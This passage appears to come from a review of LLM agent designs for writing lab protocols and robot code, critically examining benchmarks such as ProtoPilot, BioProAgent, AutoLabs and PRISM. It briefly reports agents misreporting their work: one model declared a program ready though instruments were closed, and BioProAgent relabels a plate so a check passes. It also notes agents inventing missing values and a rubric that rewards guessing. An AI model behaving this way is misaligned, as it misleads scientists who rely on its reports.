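| Refined by module | When it writes each module | Nothing in the current run, unless the system can also replan |

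### Quantities that depend on a result

Some values can only be measured after the planner writes the plan. Jiang and colleagues measured the DNA in three preparations of the same PCR product and found concentrations of 38.1, 39.9 and 57.7 nanograms per microlitre. A plan that specified the same volume of each for the next step would have added 51% more DNA from the third preparation than from the first. For equal amounts, each volume has to be the desired amount of DNA divided by the measured concentration. A plan can include that calculation instead of a number, but only if the planner identifies the volume as dependent on a measurement.

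Other values depend on how the equipment behaves. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that Claude Opus 5.5 controls by writing programs. In one task, the arm had to divide water between two dishes, putting 3 or 4 grams in each, to within half a gram. Water kept flowing into the dish after the arm received the command to stop pouring.

In the first three runs, the agent never got both dishes within tolerance. During the third, it measured about 0.8 grams of late water and stored a rule to stop that much earlier. It then filled each dish correctly with a single pulse in the fourth and fifth runs, and raised the margin to 1.2 grams during the fifth. The experiment ran each condition only once, so the exact margin isn't very informative. But 0.8 grams is a fifth of a 4-gram target, and the figure for this arm and beaker couldn't have come from a manual or published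 protocol.

The 4-gram target could safely go into the plan in advance, but a planner that also sets the point at which to stop pouring has to invent it. An executor can also use the tolerance to determine whether the dish is good enough to move on or needs a correction.

### Steps that are too coarse

A planner can treat "set up the PCR" as one step, although it involves preparing a mix, dividing it among 26 tubes and adding a different sample to most of them. A trained person can work from that one instruction, but a robot needs more detail.

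*BioPlanner*, by O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to test this level of detail. It used GPT-4 to turn 100 written protocols into pseudocode, in which each laboratory action became a function with fields for its inputs. A model then had to reconstruct the pseudocode from a description of the experiment and a list of the functions. A program could then score the choice of functions, their order and their inputs separately, instead of comparing two pieces of prose.

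The list of functions made the task easier because it showed how finely to divide the procedure, which a planner working from a one-sentence aim has to decide for itself. GPT-4 also wrote the first version of the reference pseudocode, although people checked it. The team successfully carried out one generated protocol, for growing and storing a common laboratory bacterium. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far out of date, but most later benchmarks kept the separation between operations and values.

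A plan can have the right structure and still not run. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) reports a study by Alam and Roy of workflows for Galaxy, a platform for analysing biological data. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o reached 93% structural accuracy, yet none of its workflows ran without manual correction. The models lacked the platform's vocabulary and conventions. In computer workflows like these, a failed attempt wastes little and the error message usually points to the problem, but a bench protocol can fail in more ways, with fewer messages to help identify the cause.

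Xu and colleagues cite a similar finding for physical equipment. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test in which agents could call the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory like software functions. The agents dispatched 607 protocols, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. Wrong vessels and volumes probably contributed to the failures, as did steps that were too coarse, so the low rate can't be attributed to planning alone.

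### What the executor receives

Suppose the planner reads that a buffer is a tenfold concentrate and writes the step "Add the buffer to the samples." If the executor receives only that step, it lacks the information that the buffer needs diluting. A ReAct agent might overlook the same fact, but would usually still have it in its context window.

Passing the whole plan and every result to the executor would fix this, at the cost of the long context that plan-and-execute was supposed to avoid. ProtoPilot takes a middle course. For each module, its planner passes on five things:

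- what the module has to achieve
- the earlier content that the system has already accepted
- what later modules will need from this one
- limits set by the user or the equipment
- the current state of the whole SOP

The third item is most often missing from a simple list of steps. For example, if the gel at the end of colony PCR needs a certain volume from each tube, the module that sets up the reactions has to produce at least that much.

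According to Zhu and Cai, the atomic-force microscopy study in which agents were "sleepwalking" also found that the agents' performance was sensitive to prompt formatting. Two executors could therefore handle the same facts differently if their prompts were formatted differently.

### Errors that later steps inherit

Even if each operation succeeds 99% of the time, a workflow of 20 operations succeeds only about 82% of the time, so Xu and colleagues have their agent check each step as it happens. The agent first records what it has presumably done, then reads a balance, a display or a camera image and records whether the reading agrees. In one run, it had recorded that it was holding a lid, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench. It picked the lid up again and continued.

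A rough calculation shows how much such checks could help. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and c the chance that a check detects a failure. If the agent can try a failed step once more, the chance of success becomes:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the probability of success is 0.9989 per step and about 98% for a 20-step workflow. The formula assumes that a failed step can be retried, as with a dropped lid. It doesn't apply if a sample has received the wrong reagent.

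It also assumes that steps fail independently, which is usually untrue of planning errors. If the planner counts 24 reactions instead of 26, the mix will contain too little of every reagent and will run out before the last tubes are filled. Checking each step against the plan wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the robot would have dispensed exactly what the plan specified. To catch it, the system has to compare the plan with the aim, or different parts of the plan with one another.

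### Whether a plan that looks good is helpful

Many evaluations ask people or models which of several plans is better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these opinions predict which plan works better for the person following it. They had 126 people answer 300 multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had written two plans for each question. Participants said which plan they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random.

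The participants saw one step at a time and had a calculator or a search tool. Over 4,388 attempts, the team recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. A simple average would have favoured plans that happened to go to better solvers, so the team estimated each person's skill as well:

P(correct) = sigmoid(γ × (θ − β))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the chance of success changes with skill. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. With γ = 1, a person of skill 1 has a 73% chance of success if the difficulty is 0 and a 50% chance if it is 1. Because both plans are for the same question, the plan with the lower β is more helpful. The full model also used how long correct answers took.

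People did better with the plans than without any plan, but they preferred the more helpful of two plans less than 63% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The preferences of six models trained to score answers were no better at predicting which plan would help people more. Neither was the success of a ReAct agent that followed the same plans using GPT-4o, so a plan that works for an agent may not work for a person.

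Participants did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected, so individual taste doesn't explain this result. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. In 100 failed attempts the team examined, people and agents often went wrong while carrying out a valid step.

If readers of laboratory protocols share this preference for brevity, they could favour protocols that leave out times and volumes, but this is a guess. Balepur and colleagues told the models not to reveal any intermediate answers, so the plans left out most values on purpose. A laboratory scientist is also probably a better judge of a protocol than a volunteer is of a mathematics plan. The study is mainly useful here for separating the claim that experts like a protocol from the claim that someone can follow it, since the two are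 easy to confuse.

### How ProtoPilot plans

ProtoPilot, which Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026, divides the work among three agents. An orchestrator makes and tracks the overall plan. A protocol agent uses a version of Thoth to write the steps for each module. A coding agent turns the finished SOP into instrument code.

The orchestrator first lists the modules and the constraints that apply to all of them. The protocol agent then writes one module, with proposed quantities, and the orchestrator scores it against a rubric. If the module fails, it goes back for revision, and once it passes, it becomes part of the SOP and the next module has to be consistent with it. An error in the number of samples could still get through, but the system has several chances to catch it.

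The coding agent uses a library of skills. Some cover the layout of the robot's deck or the functions in its software. Others contain experts' rules for turning vague instructions, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer", into values that a machine can use, but these rules introduce numbers that were not in the protocol.

### What the laboratory scientists preferred

Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoPilot on their own benchmark of 294 tasks based on 98 reference protocols in molecular and synthetic biology. On their rubric, ProtoPilot's protocols averaged 94.7 out of 100. BioProAgent came second, 3.2 points behind, and the general models were more than 6 points behind. ProtoPilot's score declined only slightly with difficulty, from 96.5 on the simplest tasks to 94.0 on the most complex.

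Three laboratory scientists ranked seven systems blind. On average, they put ProtoPilot first for 70.6% of requests and in the top three for 90.2%, compared with the 14.3% and 42.9% expected from random ranking. Two of the scientists put it first for 82.4% and 91.2% of requests, but the third did so for only 38.2%. Even the third scientist put it first more often than any other system, since no other system came first more than 21% of the time with any of the three.

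The scientists' preference was also weaker for complex protocols. They ranked ProtoPilot first 59.5% of the time for these, compared with 80% for the simplest. These are good results for a system that writes protocols. But the scientists ranked the protocols without carrying them out, so *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* gives a reason not to treat the ranking as a test of usability.

### From a good score to code that runs

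The execution checks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program had to be valid Python, its parameters had to match the SOP for the device, and the manufacturer's software had to accept it.

ProtoPilot passed on 96.6% of the tasks, while the best general model passed on 35.0%. A selection of the results shows how little the quality score had to do with it:

| System | Code score out of 100 | Fidelity to the protocol (%) | Passed all execution checks (%) |
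|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 95.5 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| LabScript-AI, a system for writing robot scripts | 87.5 | 97.7 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.4 | 92.7 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.8 | 97.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.3 | 97.9 | 7.5 |

Among the general models, GPT-5.5 had the best code score and followed the protocol more faithfully than ProtoPilot did, but fewer than one in five of its programs passed. The programs also needed details that the protocol did not contain, such as where each plate sat on the deck, and supplying these was evidently harder than keeping the details the protocol did contain.

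On the simplest tasks, the best general model passed 80% of the time, but no general model reached 21% on the most complex. ProtoPilot passed at least 93% of the time at every level of complexity. One would expect this pattern if each extra step gives a model another chance to break a rule, and if ProtoPilot's checks find most of the mistakes before the final test.

The team also tested the systems on four makes of laboratory robot, with 34 new tasks for each. ProtoPilot passed between 85.3% and 91.2% of the tasks, depending on the robot. LabScript-AI passed between 8.8% and 55.9%, so its results depended much more on the robot. OpenTrons-AI, which is designed for one manufacturer's robots, passed 32.4% on that platform, while ProtoPilot passed 88.2%.

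It is hard to say how much of this is due to planning module by module. ProtoPilot's coding skills were developed with information about the robots' software and feedback from code checks, which is a considerable advantage in a test of whether code passes such checks. The comparisons are between complete systems, and none compares ProtoPilot with a version that writes the whole plan at once. The same team also built both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test is desirable, particularly for the comparison with general models.

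The checks also take the SOP for granted, including any wrong incubation time in it.

### What happened in the laboratory

ProtoPilot's laboratory experiments partly tested the protocols themselves. In routine experiments, bacteria grew in all 96 wells of a plate while the blank controls stayed clear, and eight sets of dilutions gave readings in the expected order. The system then planned longer DNA-cloning experiments, which produced both requested constructs and 15 of 16 planned variants of them. DNA sequencing confirmed the results. The remaining variant failed at the PCR step.

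Before each cloning experiment, ProtoPilot asked the user about the DNA sequences, the tests for success, and the available reagents and equipment. A planner working alone would have had to guess this information. The experiments are therefore evidence for a system that can ask the user questions, and no other system was tested on the same work for comparison.

The last and longest experiment, which assembled four pieces of DNA, needed two revisions. The first came after a preparation contained an unwanted product as well as the intended one. ProtoPilot redesigned the primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine what a PCR copies, and the next preparation was clean. The second revision followed the failed attempt to put DNA into bacteria. Both times, ProtoPilot corrected the plan only after a test had exposed the problem, and the laboratory had to repeat that part of the work.

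## Direct comparisons of agent designs on laboratory tasks

The ProtoPilot tests compared complete systems. Comparing designs requires giving every agent the same task, tools and backbone model. Liu and colleagues' evaluation of BioProAgent, released in March 2026, comes fairly close. They ran ReAct, Reflexion, AutoGPT and BioProAgent with the same tools and model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### How BioProAgent controls its model

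BioProAgent uses fixed rules to determine when to search, write code and stop, whereas ReAct leaves these choices to the model. The agent is always in one state, such as drafting the protocol or repairing the code, and the model may use only that state's tools. Liu and colleagues call the agent's cycle "design, verify and rectify".

The rules depend on whether the agent has background knowledge, a draft protocol and code, and on whether the draft and the code have passed their checks. The software applies the first rule that fits:

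1. If the code has failed its check, repair the code.
2. If the draft has failed its check, repair the draft.
3. If there is background knowledge but no draft, write a draft.
4. If the draft has passed, write the code.
5. If the draft is still unchecked, check it.
6. If the code has passed, finish.

Under another rule, the agent asks for clarification when the request is unclear. Read literally, rule 4 would make the agent rewrite code that had already passed, so the real software presumably also checks whether code exists.

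A language model checks the draft for problems such as missing controls. An ordinary program checks the code against the device register, and the software does not release code with even one violation. According to Liu and colleagues, this protection works only if the register contains every relevant limit and the agent has matched the names in the protocol to the right devices.

BioProAgent can match a label to the wrong item and still pass the program. In one of the team's examples, a program draws liquid from "new_plate", a label that is not in the register. BioProAgent changes it to "plate_1" and the program passes, but the check only establishes that plate_1 exists, not that it is the plate the experiment needs.

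BioProAgent also keeps bulky material out of the context window. Device descriptions often exceed 10,000 tokens, so the software stores them elsewhere and shows the model a short label with a preview. When the model uses the label in a tool call, the software substitutes the full text. Liu and colleagues report that this cuts token use about sixfold.

### Scores for protocols and code

The tests included 160 protocols to write and 41 procedures to turn into instrument code. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were given written instructions to validate their code, repair it if it failed and not answer until it passed. The tests also included Gemini 3 Flash prompted directly, without an agent.

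| Design | Scientific score | Physical compliance | Parameter accuracy | Overall code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.322 | 0.996 | 0.287 | 0.576 |
| ReAct | 0.455 | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| Reflexion | 0.439 | 0.534 | 0.403 | 0.278 |
| AutoGPT | 0.429 | 0.911 | 0.468 | 0.540 |
| BioProAgent | 0.591 | 0.956 | 0.610 | 0.653 |

An LLM judge gives the written protocols their scientific score, with 30% of the marks for critical steps, 25% for meeting the aim, 20% for precise parameters, 15% for controls and 10% for biosafety. The other scores are for the code.

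ReAct's protocols scored 41% higher than those from direct prompting, but its code was far worse. The gain in protocols may have had little to do with procedural detail, because ReAct improved the semantic score, which measures overlap with the reference, only from 0.247 to 0.268.

As with GPT-4o, direct prompting has high compliance mainly because the code it produces is simple. BioProAgent's compliance was 0.04 lower, but its parameter accuracy was more than twice as high, which is probably a good trade-off.

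ReAct's compliance score of 0.210 probably doesn't mean that most of its programs would damage a centrifuge. Liu and colleagues report that in most of its failures, ReAct retrieved the device descriptions and then stopped with an empty output. In a later test, Reflexion scored zero for compliance, which they attribute to stray conversational text, such as apologies, that made its code unreadable to the checking program. A low average can therefore come from missing or unreadable programs as well as unsafe ones. For example, if about a fifth of ReAct's programs were sound and the rest scored zero, the average would be about 0.2. The published scores don't separate these failures, even though an unsafe program can damage an instrument and a missing one only wastes time.

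### Long protocols

The longest tests used nine complete protocols with between 16 and 238 operations each:

| Design | Tasks finished | Parameter accuracy | Physical compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | 0.114 | 0.217 |
| Reflexion | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AutoGPT | 6 of 9 (66.7%) | 0.409 | 0.644 |
| BioProAgent | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0.718 | 0.950 |

ReAct finished nearly every task but got almost none of the settings right. Liu and colleagues define success as perfect compliance, but the completion figure can't follow that definition, because eight perfectly compliant programs out of nine would have given ReAct an average of at least 0.89. The figure probably counts tasks in which the agent reached some kind of final answer.

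The same problem affects BioProAgent's perfect completion rate. Liu and colleagues describe it as 547 correct decisions in a row, one for each operation in the nine protocols, but that is hard to reconcile with a parameter accuracy of 0.718.

The logs for one sample-preparation task may help explain why the other agents did badly. BioProAgent finished in eight steps, using 10,329 tokens. ReAct stopped at step 7, when the device descriptions had filled its context window. AutoGPT kept looking things up until it ran out of context at step 45, after 59,278 tokens, and never wrote the code. In other runs it looked up a buffer's composition, then its pH, then its supplier.

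These totals are far smaller than the millions of tokens per task that agents processed in the FrontierChallenge tests. The test software may therefore have set a tight limit on context, which would have hurt ReAct and AutoGPT much more than an agent designed to conserve context. ReAct might do better with a higher limit, though it could still overlook an earlier value.

### Faulty code and the forced-check version of ReAct

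In another test, the agents had to repair 30 faulty programs. Ten contained unknown labels, ten unsafe settings, and ten had steps in the wrong order, such as sealing a plate before adding liquid. BioProAgent repaired 27. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT repaired none, and ReAct got stuck in a loop in 40% of cases.

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT all scored 0.000 on compliance, even though the faulty programs would have scored 0.782 unchanged. The agents therefore evidently failed to return any usable code, rather than simply overlooking the faults.

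Liu and colleagues tested whether a stricter instruction to check its work would help ReAct, using a version that could not stop until its code had passed the check. This version repaired nothing and looped in every case. They attribute this to the long, broken programs that the agent had to reread at each attempt.

The result is good evidence that a forced check is not enough if the agent cannot make the repair. It is weaker evidence for BioProAgent's control rules, because BioProAgent also stores programs outside the context window. Testing a ReAct agent with both the forced check and that storage would have separated the two explanations, but the team does not report such a test.

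### Removing parts of BioProAgent

The team also removed parts of BioProAgent one at a time. A dash means that there is no result:

| Version | Scientific score | Compliance of new code | Code score on long protocols | Compliance after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.591 | 0.956 | 0.668 | 0.925 |
| Without control rules | 0.262 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.782 |
| Without checks | 0.563 | 0.902 | 0.648 | 0.782 |
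| Without retrieval | 0.561 | 0.889 | 0.657 | – |
| Without clarifying questions | 0.403 | – | 0.632 | – |

Removing the control rules reduced performance the most, but the resulting agent wrote worse protocols than direct prompting and less compliant code than ReAct. Software designed around a controller apparently doesn't become an ordinary agent without it. The drop is therefore larger than the gain the same rules would bring to a working ReAct agent.

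Without its checks, BioProAgent still scored 0.902 on compliance for new code, while ReAct scored 0.210. Most of this advantage must therefore come from something other than catching bad settings. The most likely explanation is that the fixed order of stages gets the agent to write a program every time. The checks mattered much more for faulty code, where removing them left compliance at 0.782, the same score as the unrepaired programs.

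Retrieval added only 0.030 to the scientific score (p = 0.025). The agent already had control rules, checks and clarifying questions, so this gain does not predict how plain RAG would perform. Parameters also account for only 20% of the judge's marks, so retrieval could improve the numbers in a protocol without changing the total much.

Clarifying questions contributed 0.188, six times as much as retrieval. In the published log, the clarifying step supplied a sample volume and a kit number, details of one experiment that a literature search is unlikely to find.

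### Reasoning models with and without the controller

BioProAgent's rules might only compensate for a small, fast model. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested two larger models that reason at length before answering, both by direct prompting and inside BioProAgent:

| Model | Design | Parameter accuracy on long protocols | Faulty programs repaired | Seconds per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | Direct prompting | 0.414 | 28 of 30 | 196 |
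| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | BioProAgent | 0.366 | 28 of 30 | 1,313 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning version | Direct prompting | 0.439 | 22 of 30 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning version | BioProAgent | 0.256 | 27 of 30 | 316 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BioProAgent | 0.718 | 27 of 30 | 128 |

DeepSeek did as well on repairs without an agent as it did inside BioProAgent, and took less than a sixth of the time. BioProAgent's controller helped Gemini 3 Pro with repairs but made both reasoning models worse on long protocols. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the long reasoning these models produce in every state, which filled the working memory until the models stopped following the required format.

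These results weaken the paper's broader claim that rules like BioProAgent's are essential for reliable laboratory agents. They are consistent with the narrower claim that this controller suits Gemini 3 Flash, but even this claim is uncertain for long protocols, because the team reports no direct-prompting result for Gemini 3 Flash on them. All three models are now at least one generation behind the latest.

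### What the BioProAgent comparison leaves out

All of the BioProAgent tests were simulations, so they could not reveal a bubble in a pipette tip or an incubation that was too short. They included only nine long protocols, so one more failure would lower the completion rate by 11 percentage points. The team that ran the tests also built the winning system, chose the other agents' instructions and extended the benchmark for these tests.

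The instructions matter particularly for the scientific score. BioProAgent's planning prompt lists negative, positive and blank controls, and its draft check covers controls and biosafety, which the judge also rewards. The instructions that Liu and colleagues published for the other agents cover code and validation. ReAct could use the same draft-checking tool but had no published instruction to do so. Still, BioProAgent's protocols also did well on another team's rubric, coming second to ProtoPilot's in a later evaluation by Jiang and colleagues.

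The larger gap is that the comparison included no plain RAG system and no baseline that Liu and colleagues labelled plan-and-execute. BioProAgent retrieves documents, drafts the whole protocol before coding it and revises after a failed check, so it borrows from all three designs. Its win over ReAct therefore does not show that either RAG or plan-and-execute is better than ReAct.

No preprint seems to have compared RAG, ReAct and plan-and-execute agents on the same laboratory task, though a specialist journal may have published such a study. The BioMARS 2.0 evaluation compared basic RAG with a system that also plans, but did not include a ReAct agent. Huang and colleagues compared ReAct with plain prompting on two datasets, but they tested research plans rather than laboratory procedures.

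### AutoLabs and the effect of each component

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) varied one system's components more systematically. The system, also called AutoLabs, turns a plain-language request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

One version used a single agent. In the other, a supervisor passed work to five specialised agents, which clarified the request, calculated amounts, arranged the vials, chose steps such as heating and stirring, and wrote the final procedure. Some configurations also had calculation tools or a self-check. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, an early reasoning model. A mixed setup used o3-mini to clarify the request and GPT-4o for everything else.

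The team tested 20 configurations on five experiments, with ten runs each. The easiest experiment was preparing eight calibration samples, and the hardest involved several plates and timed reactions. Whenever an agent asked a question, the software told it to use its best judgment.

For steps, the team calculated an F1 score against a reference procedure. For amounts, it compared the contents of every vial with the reference:

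error = √(mean of (generated amount − reference amount)²) ÷ (largest − smallest reference amount)

If the reference amounts run from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, an error of 0.03 means amounts are typically off by about 30 microlitres. The measure is much less sensitive to proportional mistakes in small volumes. Writing 20 microlitres instead of 2 is a tenfold mistake, but it gives an error of only 0.018 for that vial.

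Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the largest difference, cutting the error in amounts by 75% for single agents and 83% for groups of agents. The steps improved only slightly, with the average F1 score for single agents rising from 0.785 to 0.814. GPT-4o often chose the right steps but got the quantities wrong.

In one experiment, GPT-4o treated a 1% solution of an additive as if it were the pure additive. A vial that needs 5 microlitres of the pure additive needs 500 microlitres of a 1% solution, so this mistake can leave the vial with a hundredth of the additive it needs. The concentration was in the request, so GPT-4o did not need retrieval to get this right.

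The benefit of dividing the work among multiple agents was less clear. With o3-mini, calculation tools and a guided self-check, the multi-agent version had the lowest error in amounts of any configuration (0.03), but the single-agent version had the highest F1 score for steps (0.87). Among the multi-agent versions, using o3-mini throughout gave a lower error in amounts than mixing models (0.03 compared with 0.09), but also a lower F1 score for steps (0.80 compared with 0.86). Much of the drop in F1 score came from adding water in several steps instead of one, which is inefficient but chemically harmless.

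Guided self-checks covered one kind of mistake at a time, such as inconsistent units or missing delays, and mainly improved the steps. Unguided self-checks were general reviews, repeated up to five times, and mainly improved the amounts. They reduced the error in the amounts by 37% for the single agent with GPT-4o and by more than half for the others.

But o3-mini did the unguided check even when GPT-4o had written the protocol. Some of the apparent benefit of self-correction therefore came from using a better model, as Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge.

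The o3-mini agents rarely used the calculation tools. For GPT-4o, the tools improved the amounts in the two hardest experiments but made them worse in another, where the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" and received the wrong concentration. The calculator processed the query as entered, so its output gave no sign of the mistake.

The team also gave the clarifying agent retrieved procedures from three similar past experiments. In a mixed version without tools or self-checks, this raised the F1 score for settings such as heating and stirring in the hardest experiment from 0.49 to 0.63. The original prompt lacked suitable ranges for some of those settings, which past procedures from the same robot may contain.

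That result did not hold across configurations. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that in the journal version of AutoLabs, published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026, retrieval helped one configuration in nearly all experiments and made another worse. The published explanation is that retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

Human help had mixed effects too. An expert on the robot improved most results, but overlooked missing stirring commands and a delay that broke the timing of the hardest experiment. When three data scientists and software engineers only answered the agent's questions, the protocols for the easy and moderately difficult experiments were less accurate than with the automatic reply, so vague answers can be worse than none.

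PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that every experiment was successfully translated into steps for the robot. According to Rock-Torcivia, the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, though it could load the instructions for the first four every time and had occasional trouble with the fifth.

### One agent or several in PRISM

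In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a standard set-up for qPCR, a form of PCR that measures DNA by fluorescence as the reaction runs. They define an agent more narrowly than usual, as one call to a language model with its own instructions. In the multi-agent version, four agents using the same backbone model search the web for a procedure, turn it into a structured plan, criticise the plan and correct it. The single-agent version does all of this in one continuous reasoning process.

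The team tested five models with two kinds of prompt. The detailed prompt gave the volumes, the plate layout and the format for each step. The open prompt gave the aim, the total volume and the positions of the plates on the robot, and left the model to work out the rest.

Hsu and colleagues report F1 scores, but these match a simple count of the criteria that each protocol met. Five out of six gives 0.91, for example, and four out of six gives 0.80. The counts are easier to interpret:

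| Model | Detailed prompt, several agents (of 6) | Detailed prompt, one agent (of 6) | Open prompt, several agents (of 8) | Open prompt, one agent (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The single-agent design did at least as well as the multi-agent design for every model when prompts were detailed. With open prompts, the multi-agent design did better for three models and worse for the two Gemini models. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the multi-agent design is more accurate, but this overstates the results, because when GPT-5 is excluded, the multi-agent protocols met 13 of 32 criteria under open prompts and the single-agent protocols met 15.

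A good reason to set GPT-5 aside is that the reference protocol was its own multi-agent answer to the detailed prompt, approved by a biologist, so its perfect score in that column was inevitable. Another criterion was the exact format of the steps, which every model except GPT-5 failed in all four conditions.

Volume is the most important criterion for procedural detail. Under detailed prompts, the volumes were right in all five single-agent protocols and four of the five multi-agent ones. Under open prompts, they were right in two single-agent protocols and one multi-agent protocol. Including the volumes in the prompt evidently mattered much more than the number of agents. There was apparently only one protocol per combination, which is too few to establish which version handles volumes better.

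Repeated criticism did not reliably improve the protocols. After up to three rounds of correction, GPT-5 produced a correct protocol in all four conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in one, and the other models never did. Between rounds, the models made some protocols worse by adding redundant steps, changing volumes to impractical ones or altering correct actions.

Hsu and colleagues found a clearer advantage to using several agents on Cell Painting, a longer procedure in which the order of staining and washing matters. Single agents often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the multi-agent protocol was complete and consistent. This fits the idea that dividing the work helps more as protocols get longer, but the evidence is a biologist's descriptive review of the protocols, with no scores to compare.

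### Self-review and simulation

PRISM also tests the robot commands in a simulated copy of the laboratory before the real machines run them. Six models translated the same PCR plan into commands, and all except GPT-5 left out the steps for opening the PCR machine and the plate reader before putting a plate in. People rarely write such steps down because they are obvious at the bench.

After the simulator reported each collision, the five models corrected their programs within two or three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed every instance of the error after one message, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the instance in the message.

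To see whether a model could find such errors without the simulator, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan that would leave two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its commands, the model found the conflict and moved one plate, which blocked a position that the other plate needed. It found and fixed that problem too, then reported that the program was ready to run, although the machines were still closed and some plates faced the wrong way.

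In this test of one model on one plan, the model found the conflicts it could work out from the plan but missed the physical details that the simulator would have caught. The simulator also misses some errors, because it does not model liquids, chemistry or biology. A program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed every simulated check even though it never peeled the seal off the plate before the fluorescence reading, and a researcher had to point out the missing step.

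## What agents do when information is missing

Sometimes the volume for a medium change is not in the retrieved article, the user's request or anything the model learned in training. All three designs then have the same problem, because retrieval cannot find an unpublished number, a ReAct loop has nowhere to look it up, and a planner has no value to put in the plan. The agent's response matters because it can hide the gap or show it to a person.

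### Four responses to a missing value

An agent can invent a value, assume a default, leave the field blank or ask a person. Unlike an invented value such as 2 mL, a default comes from a rule that someone can check. For example, a reader can look up the BioMARS 2.0 default of removing all the old medium and decide whether it suits the experiment.

| Design | Invent a value | Assume a default | Leave it blank | Ask a person |
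|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Likely, because the model has to finish its answer in one pass | Possible if the prompt or a passage supplies one | Possible if the prompt calls for it | Only by returning a question instead of a protocol |
| ReAct | Possible, because the model decides when to finish | Possible, for example by accepting a tool's standard setting | Possible, because the loop does not check for gaps | Easy if asking is one of the available actions |
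| Plan-and-execute | Likely if the planner has to specify every step in advance | Likely in an executor that lacks the wider context | Easy if the plan has labelled blanks | Easy before planning starts, harder during a run |

These tendencies follow from how the designs work, but none of the comparisons described so far counted how often each design responds in each way. The checks and scores applied to a model may matter as much as the design. In BioProAgent's evaluation, an empty field loses marks for both the field and its value, whereas a wrong value within the instrument's limits loses marks only for the value, so an agent built to score well should guess. The BioMARS 2.0 rubric gives credit for not guessing, and both models tested scored above 95 out of 100 for dealing with unknown information.

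In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) measured how reliable invented values are, which is rarely done. They had DeepSeek-flash act as a laboratory and report results for experiments that a real laboratory had already done. When the model had only a description of the task, 41% of its answers deviated from the real record, and 31% changed when the same request was repeated. These figures fell to 14% and 8% when the model was given the laboratory's raw files, and to 2% and 4% for an agent that could also search the files and run calculations on them.

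The 41% figure is for instrument readings, so it is not an error rate for invented volumes or incubation times. But it shows that many guesses are close enough to pass, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

### Details missed and details added

An agent can also act as if a value is missing when it is in the documents. In October 2026, Poon, Goneos and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, using protocols for single-cell sequencing, which reads the genetic material of individual cells. These protocols attach short pieces of known DNA to the material so that software can tell which cell each reading came from. The analysis depends on knowing exactly which pieces are where.

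For each protocol, the agents received a fixed set of documents, including the written procedure, the research article, supplementary files and figures, and could not search the web. They had to list the short DNA pieces and trace how each step changed the molecules. A program then compared the results with a reference that a human expert had checked. The team analysed errors in 100 outputs, one from each of ten systems on each of ten protocols:

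| Type of discrepancy | Outputs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Structure of the intermediate molecules | 100 |
| Links between steps, or which products to keep | 100 |
| Information missing that the source could supply | 88 |
| Addition that the reference does not support | 77 |
| Wrong operation or target | 24 |
| Wrong strand or direction | 8 |

At least 65 of the outputs must have had both a missing detail and an unsupported one, since 88 and 77 add up to 165. A detailed protocol can therefore still omit details that its source contains.

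The counts make the agents look worse than they were, because they treat an output with one omission the same as an output with twenty. The categories also overlap, and Poon and colleagues acknowledge that the program can penalise a chemically valid step that is missing from the reference. On a larger set of 20 protocols, four agents had average F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.81 for the steps themselves, which is reasonably good.

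Some of the additions may have come from the models' training data. When agents received a protocol's name but no documents, their average scores fell, but none of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The training data evidently contained a lot of information about published sequencing protocols. That helps with a well-known protocol, but could lead an agent to add details from the wrong version when a laboratory uses its own variant.

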